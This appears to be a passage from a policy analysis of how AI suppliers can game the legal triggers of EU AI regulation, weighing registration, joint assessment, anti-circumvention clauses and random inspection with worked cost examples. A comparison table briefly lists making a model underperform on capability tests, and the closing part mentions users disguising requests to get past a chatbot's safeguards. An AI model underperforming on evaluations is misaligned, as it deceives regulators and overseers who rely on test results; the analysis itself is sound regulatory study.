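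The supplier is indifferent between complying and redesigning to avoid the trigger when the chance of detection is 35%. If the chance is only 10%, legislators would have to raise the penalty above €3.5 million, or the cost of redesign above €300,000, to change its choice. Real firms rarely know these numbers, and some comply because they think they should or because customers expect it. The formula still helps show what each legal design changes.

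### Judging a product by all of its sales material

The easiest way to game a function-based trigger is to prohibit high-risk uses in the terms of service. Under the European Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk systems, this prohibition does not count if the provider's examples, marketing or overall presentation promote the excluded use. Any limit on use must be clear, concrete and consistent across the instructions, contracts, advertising and technical documents. If a provider presents its system as suitable for almost anything without consistently excluding high-risk uses, the guidelines treat the provider as intending those uses too, particularly if they are feasible and foreseeable given what the system can do.

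This approach raises the redesign cost. The supplier in the example can no longer keep "find your best candidates" on its home page and rely on a disclaimer. If removing the claim everywhere costs it €300,000 in sales, gaming the trigger costs €450,000 in total, which is more than it saves.

However, a provider can describe its product consistently and the harmful use can still happen. Suppose a company sells a general chatbot, excludes recruitment in every document, and never mentions hiring in its advertising. A small recruitment agency uses the chatbot to rank candidates anyway. According to the Commission's draft, a customer that changes a system's intended purpose in a way that makes it high-risk can take on the provider's duties. The chatbot's maker would normally have to help the agency with documentation and technical access. But under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament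 and of the Council* (2026), it doesn't have to if it has clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. A clear exclusion can therefore free the maker from both the provider's duties and the duty to help, while the agency becomes responsible for a system it can't inspect.

Consistent descriptions also don't guarantee that similar products get similar treatment, as the two identical AI scribes in the British guidance show.

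### Assessing linked systems together

A supplier can also divide one regulated task among several products. One tool might extract each applicant's years of experience, another might compare that experience with the job's requirements, and a third might sort the results. The first tool, considered alone, could qualify as performing a narrow procedural task.

The European Commission's draft treats connected tools as a single system if their combined purpose or joint outputs materially influence decisions about individuals, so an exemption that one tool might have had no longer applies. The same principle covers AI agents that carry out linked actions, for example if one agent reads applications and passes its notes to another that recommends candidates. To avoid being covered, the supplier would have to disconnect the tools, which would remove the ranking that customers pay for.

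A procedural function linked to a high-risk system can keep its exemption if it is separable and doesn't feed outputs that materially influence the case. An interview scheduler sold alongside a ranking tool could qualify. A CV parser is harder to classify because it may be exempt when a recruiter reads its tables but not when they feed into a ranking tool, even though the parser does the same work. Its maker would need to know what customers connect it to, and customers can change that quickly.

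Responsibility is also unclear when unrelated companies supply the parts. In SCHUFA, the Court of Justice closed a similar gap between the company that calculated a score and the bank that used it. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on how the AI Act divides responsibility between companies, which may settle some of these cases.

Legislators could use joint assessment for AI models too. A rule that added up successive rounds of training would cover a company that modifies a model three times but stays below the one-third threshold each time.

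### Making exempt systems visible

An authority can't check an exemption if it doesn't know that a provider has claimed one. Under the AI Act, a provider that considers its system exempt from the high-risk class must write down its reasons before putting the system on the market, and must register the system in a public EU database. Under the European Commission's draft, the written reasons should cover the system's purpose, which condition for exemption applies, and why the system doesn't profile people.

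In November 2025 the Commission proposed to end registration for these systems while keeping the written assessment. Morrison Foerster's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* welcomed this as relief from a disproportionate burden, since the systems pose no significant risk. That is fair if a provider has classified its product correctly, but registration exists partly to help others check whether it has.

The European Data Protection Board, which brings together national data protection authorities, and the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, opposed the change. Their *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 1/2026* (2026) argues that registration informs the public and the authorities, and lets customers check an exempt system before they buy it. It says that without registration, providers would have an incentive to claim the exemption "without critical analysis". Their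 press release (2026) adds that some might do so to avoid public scrutiny. The two bodies also expected the administrative savings to be marginal, according to DLA Piper's *Navigating Simplification Without Sacrificing Safeguards*. EDRi's *AI Omnibus* reports that 60 organisations, public authorities and individuals signed a letter against the proposal.

Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, both restored the duty, as A&O Shearman reported in April 2026. The final law calls registration "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability" but shortens the form, so providers no longer have to summarize their reasons or list the member states where they offer the system. The public can therefore see which condition a provider relies on, but not why. The data protection bodies had valued registration partly because it would make those reasons public.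 Authorities can still ask for the full assessment.

Even the shorter form could raise the chance of detection. An official, journalist or competitor could look up every recruitment tool registered as "preparatory" and compare the entry with the supplier's website. In New York, by contrast, nobody can tell whether an employer considers itself exempt or is ignoring the law.

Only providers that accept that their system serves a listed use, such as recruitment, have to register an exemption in the database. A supplier that denies its product is for recruitment doesn't appear there. Inspecting only registered systems would reward that denial, so authorities also need to search for products missing from the database.

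### Clauses against circumvention

Legislators can ban attempts to avoid a law without predicting each method, as the AI Act does for high-risk systems. According to the European Commission's *Article 80* page, an authority with sufficient reason to doubt an exemption must evaluate the system. If the system is high-risk, the authority orders the provider to bring it into compliance. The provider faces fines if it fails to do so in time, or if the authority establishes that the provider misclassified the system "in order to circumvent" the requirements.

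Proof of purpose therefore matters a great deal. Suppose the authority detects 40% of misclassified systems but can never prove why the provider misclassified them. A provider that corrects its system in time would pay no fine under this article, only the €400,000 it should have spent at the start. Gaming would cost 50,000 + 0.4 × 400,000 = €210,000 on average, so the provider would again game the line, despite the higher chance of detection.

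Article 13 of the EU's Digital Markets Act, which regulates the largest online platforms, is broader. It bans companies from dividing up their services to stay below the act's quantitative thresholds. It also bans large platforms from undermining their duties through contracts, technical measures or interface design. The Commission's first fines under the act, €500 million for Apple and €200 million for Meta in April 2025, were for breaches of specific duties, so they provide little evidence of whether the ban on splitting services deters anyone.

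Tax authorities have more experience with anti-avoidance clauses. Under the EU's 2016 directive against tax avoidance, they must tax a company as if an arrangement didn't exist if the company made it mainly to gain an advantage that defeats the purpose of the tax law, and without valid commercial reasons. The United Kingdom has had a similar rule since 2013, with an independent panel that gives opinions on individual schemes. In its first opinion, in 2017, the panel concluded that a company had not acted reasonably when it paid its directors in gold instead of cash.

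Such cases show that authorities can use a general clause against a scheme that a detailed rule missed. But we can't tell from them how many schemes the clause prevents, because a company that drops a plan on its lawyer's advice leaves no record. The clause may also deter less in AI regulation, because an AI authority may never hear of the product, whereas tax authorities receive a return from every company each year.

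An authority could avoid having to prove purpose by asking only whether the regulated activity had stayed the same. If a tool ranked candidates before its redesign and still does, the supplier's motive wouldn't matter. But this test can't distinguish gaming from an honest mistake, so it suits orders better than large fines.

### Several criteria and a presumption

Adding criteria to a trigger makes it harder to game only if meeting any one of them is enough to trigger the duty. Suppose a duty depends on two features of a product, and a firm can change one for €50,000 and the other for €500,000. If the duty applies only when both features are present, the firm can avoid it by changing the cheaper one for €50,000. If either feature is enough, the firm has to change both, at a cost of €550,000. Nvidia avoided the first US chip controls by changing only the cheaper feature, until the 2023 rule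 ended that option.

If any one feature can trigger the law, the law will cover more harmless products. A rebuttable presumption can reduce this problem. Products above a threshold are regulated by default, but a maker can present evidence that its product doesn't need regulation.

The Digital Markets Act shows that a regulator can depart from such a presumption in both directions. The Commission generally presumes that a platform service with at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU is an important gateway for businesses to reach customers. In 2023 it accepted arguments that Gmail, Outlook.com and Samsung's web browser shouldn't be regulated even though they met the thresholds. In 2024 it regulated Apple's iPadOS, which didn't meet them, so a company can't be sure of escaping regulation by keeping its user numbers just below the threshold.

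The EU's power to designate AI models trained with fewer than 10^25 operations follows the same logic. So does the exemption for high-risk uses, because a provider must show that it meets one of the four conditions. In practice, though, the provider first decides for itself whether it qualifies, and can sell its product until an authority objects. The platforms, by contrast, had to tell the Commission when they reached the thresholds, so the Commission scrutinized their arguments from the start.

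A presumption is expensive to operate because the authority needs staff who can assess the evidence. Large companies can also afford better evidence than small ones. A presumption makes more sense for a few large models or platforms than for millions of edited photographs.

### Smaller steps instead of one large one

Firms have less to gain from gaming a line if the duties increase gradually. Suppose legislators divide the €400,000 of high-risk duties into four steps of €100,000 each. A supplier just above a step would save €100,000 by gaming it, which is less than the €150,000 that gaming costs, so it complies. But a supplier on the highest step could save the full €400,000 by posing as the simplest kind of tool, so steps work only if it costs more to keep up the pretence when the tool is further from what it claims to be.

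Lighter duties can protect more people than stricter ones if more firms comply. Suppose the full duties would prevent ten wrongful rejections at each supplier that complies, but only 30 of 100 borderline suppliers comply, so 300 rejections are prevented. Duties half as effective would prevent 500 if all 100 suppliers complied. But if 60 suppliers would have complied with the full duties, those duties would have prevented 600, and the lighter ones would protect fewer people.

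The European Union has graded some duties by company size. Companies that outgrew the legal definition of a small or medium-sized business used to face the rules for large companies immediately. The 2026 amendments introduced an intermediate class, "small mid-caps", which can use simplified documentation and faces lower maximum fines. This makes growth less costly but does not reduce the jump in duties between an exempt system and a high-risk one.

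It also creates a new jump in the maximum fine. For most breaches, a small mid-cap's fine is capped at €15 million or 3% of its turnover, whichever is *lower*, while a large company's is capped at whichever is *higher*. A company with a turnover of €100 million could therefore be fined up to €3 million as a small mid-cap, but up to €15 million if it hired enough people to leave that class.

Smaller fines make gaming cheaper too. A start-up with a turnover of €5 million faces a maximum fine of €150,000. If it spent €50,000 on a redesign that the authority was certain to detect, and the only penalty was a fine, gaming would cost at most €200,000, half the cost of complying. An order to comply or withdraw the product would be a much stronger deterrent.

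### Revising the line on a schedule

Regular revision shortens how long a firm benefits from a redesign. Suppose the €400,000 covers four years of compliance and the legal line moves every year. The supplier must then rewrite its product pages four times, so gaming costs 4 × 50,000 + 100,000 = €300,000, which is still less than complying. If each redesign cost €80,000, the total would be €420,000 and the supplier would comply. Revision is therefore more effective against firms that have to change a physical product, such as a chip, than against firms that only have to change a description.

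The AI Act provides for an annual review of the list of high-risk uses. The Commission can also add or remove uses, or change the conditions for exemption, without a full new law. Under the amended Act, such a change takes effect only if neither Parliament nor the Council objects within three months, or six if they extend the period.

Scheduled work can still finish late. The EU asked its standards bodies to write the technical standards for high-risk AI by April 2025 and then extended the deadline to August, but they missed both dates. They had published only one standard by October 2026, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). Each revision can also weaken the law, and companies have a reason to lobby for that. Before the high-risk rules had started to apply, the Commission proposed ending the registration of exempt systems.

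Existing products cause another difficulty, because the high-risk duties generally won't apply to a system that was on the market before the starting date unless its design later changes significantly. A supplier of recruitment software therefore has a reason to launch before 2 December 2027 and to describe every later update as minor. Systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change. Legislators who revise a line could set a similar final date for all systems.

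### Inspectors whom the firm neither chooses nor pays

In the Gujarat experiment, false reports fell sharply once plants no longer chose or paid their own auditors. An AI authority could likewise send its own inspectors to a random sample of exempt systems each year.

Suppose 1,000 systems are in the database and the authority inspects 100 a year. A system that stays on the market for five years has a 41% chance (1 − 0.9^5) of being inspected at least once. If inspectors always recognised a wrong classification, that would deter the supplier in the example. If they recognised only half of them, the chance of detection would fall to about 23%, and the supplier would still misclassify its system.

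Random checks also show how common wrong classifications are. If inspectors checked 100 of 1,000 systems at random and found 12 wrong classifications, the true number among all 1,000 would probably be between 70 and 200. Complaints can't provide such an estimate, because people complain only about the systems they know about.

The 2026 amendments let the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, appoint independent experts and auditors. It can also order companies to explain their systems, give access to them and keep relevant data. But these powers cover only some systems, mainly those made by the same corporate group as their underlying general-purpose model, and those in very large platforms and search engines. National authorities supervise most of the others. These provisions do not require the AI Office to choose systems at random.

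A national authority needs "sufficient reason" to open a formal evaluation of an exemption. But Article 80 also allows "appropriate checks" that draw on the EU database. An authority could probably start with a short random check and open an evaluation only if the system looked misclassified. Even a short check takes skilled staff. It can show whether a tool ranks candidates, but an inspector may need months of records to find out whether recruiters ever depart from the ranking.

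### What stricter designs cost

Most of these designs make the law less predictable. An honest supplier might earn €80,000 from a harmless scheduling tool but see a 10% chance that an authority will wrongly classify it as high-risk, which would cost the supplier €1 million. The expected loss is €100,000, so the supplier may withdraw the tool. Giving providers time to correct a mistake before fining them reduces this risk, but also weakens the deterrent against gaming. To limit that effect, an authority could order a correction when a provider registered its system and documented a plausible reason for its classification, and fine a provider that hid relevant facts.

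Vague tests are especially hard on small firms, because they pay about as much for a legal opinion as large competitors do. The European Commission invites providers who are unsure to ask its AI Act service desk or a national authority. Free advice helps, especially if officials publish the answers, but it won't bind a court.

Broad coverage can make content labels less useful. Suppose a social media feed contains 20 deceptive AI pictures and 80 real photographs with minor AI retouching. If the platform labels only the deceptive pictures, viewers learn from each label that a picture is deceptive. If it labels all 100, four out of five labels are on harmless photographs, and viewers may start to ignore them. Anti-circumvention clauses therefore suit hidden marks better than visible labels, because unnecessary hidden marks don't distract viewers.

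Officials also gain discretion, which they may use inconsistently or under political pressure. The European Union has set some limits on the AI Office's discretion. The Office must tell a company its preliminary findings before deciding that there was a breach, give the company access to the file, and publish its decisions. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase a fine. Published decisions also help other companies predict how the Office will treat them.

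### Function and capability compared

Firms can game a function-based trigger by changing how they describe a product or how they divide and supervise its work, but they can game a capability-based trigger only by changing the product or influencing the test.

| Method | Trigger | Designs that help | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call a ranking tool an "organiser" | Function | Reading all sales material, registration | A consistent exclusion that customers ignore |
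| Split one task among several tools | Function | Joint assessment | Parts from unrelated suppliers |
| Add a reviewer who approves everything | Function | Independent inspection of decision records | Reviewers who look at each case but always agree |
| Choose easy tests, or make a model underperform | Capability | Independent testers, several criteria | Abilities that no test reveals |
| Switch off a feature that users can easily restore | Capability | Testing foreseeable changes as well as the original | Major technical modifications |
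| Stay just below a fixed score | Capability | A presumption with a power to designate, scheduled revision | Gaming until the authority acts |

A capability-based trigger is harder to evade by describing a product differently, but it can cover far too many systems. Almost any good chatbot can rank CVs, so a law that treated this ability alone as high-risk would cover nearly every chatbot on the market.

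The EU's new ban on AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent lets providers that don't intend such use sell a capable system if it has adequate safeguards. The safeguards must match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent such images or make them sufficiently unlikely, even when users try to bypass the safeguards in foreseeable ways. The provider must also respond to misuse that it observes or others report. A disclaimer isn't enough, so the cheapest way to comply is to make the product safer.

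Legislators could try the same approach for recruitment by requiring a chatbot provider whose terms exclude hiring to make the chatbot decline obvious requests to rank applicants. An employer could still disguise a request, for example by asking which of twenty "profiles" best fits a "project". The chatbot might also refuse to tell an applicant which of two versions of her own CV is better.
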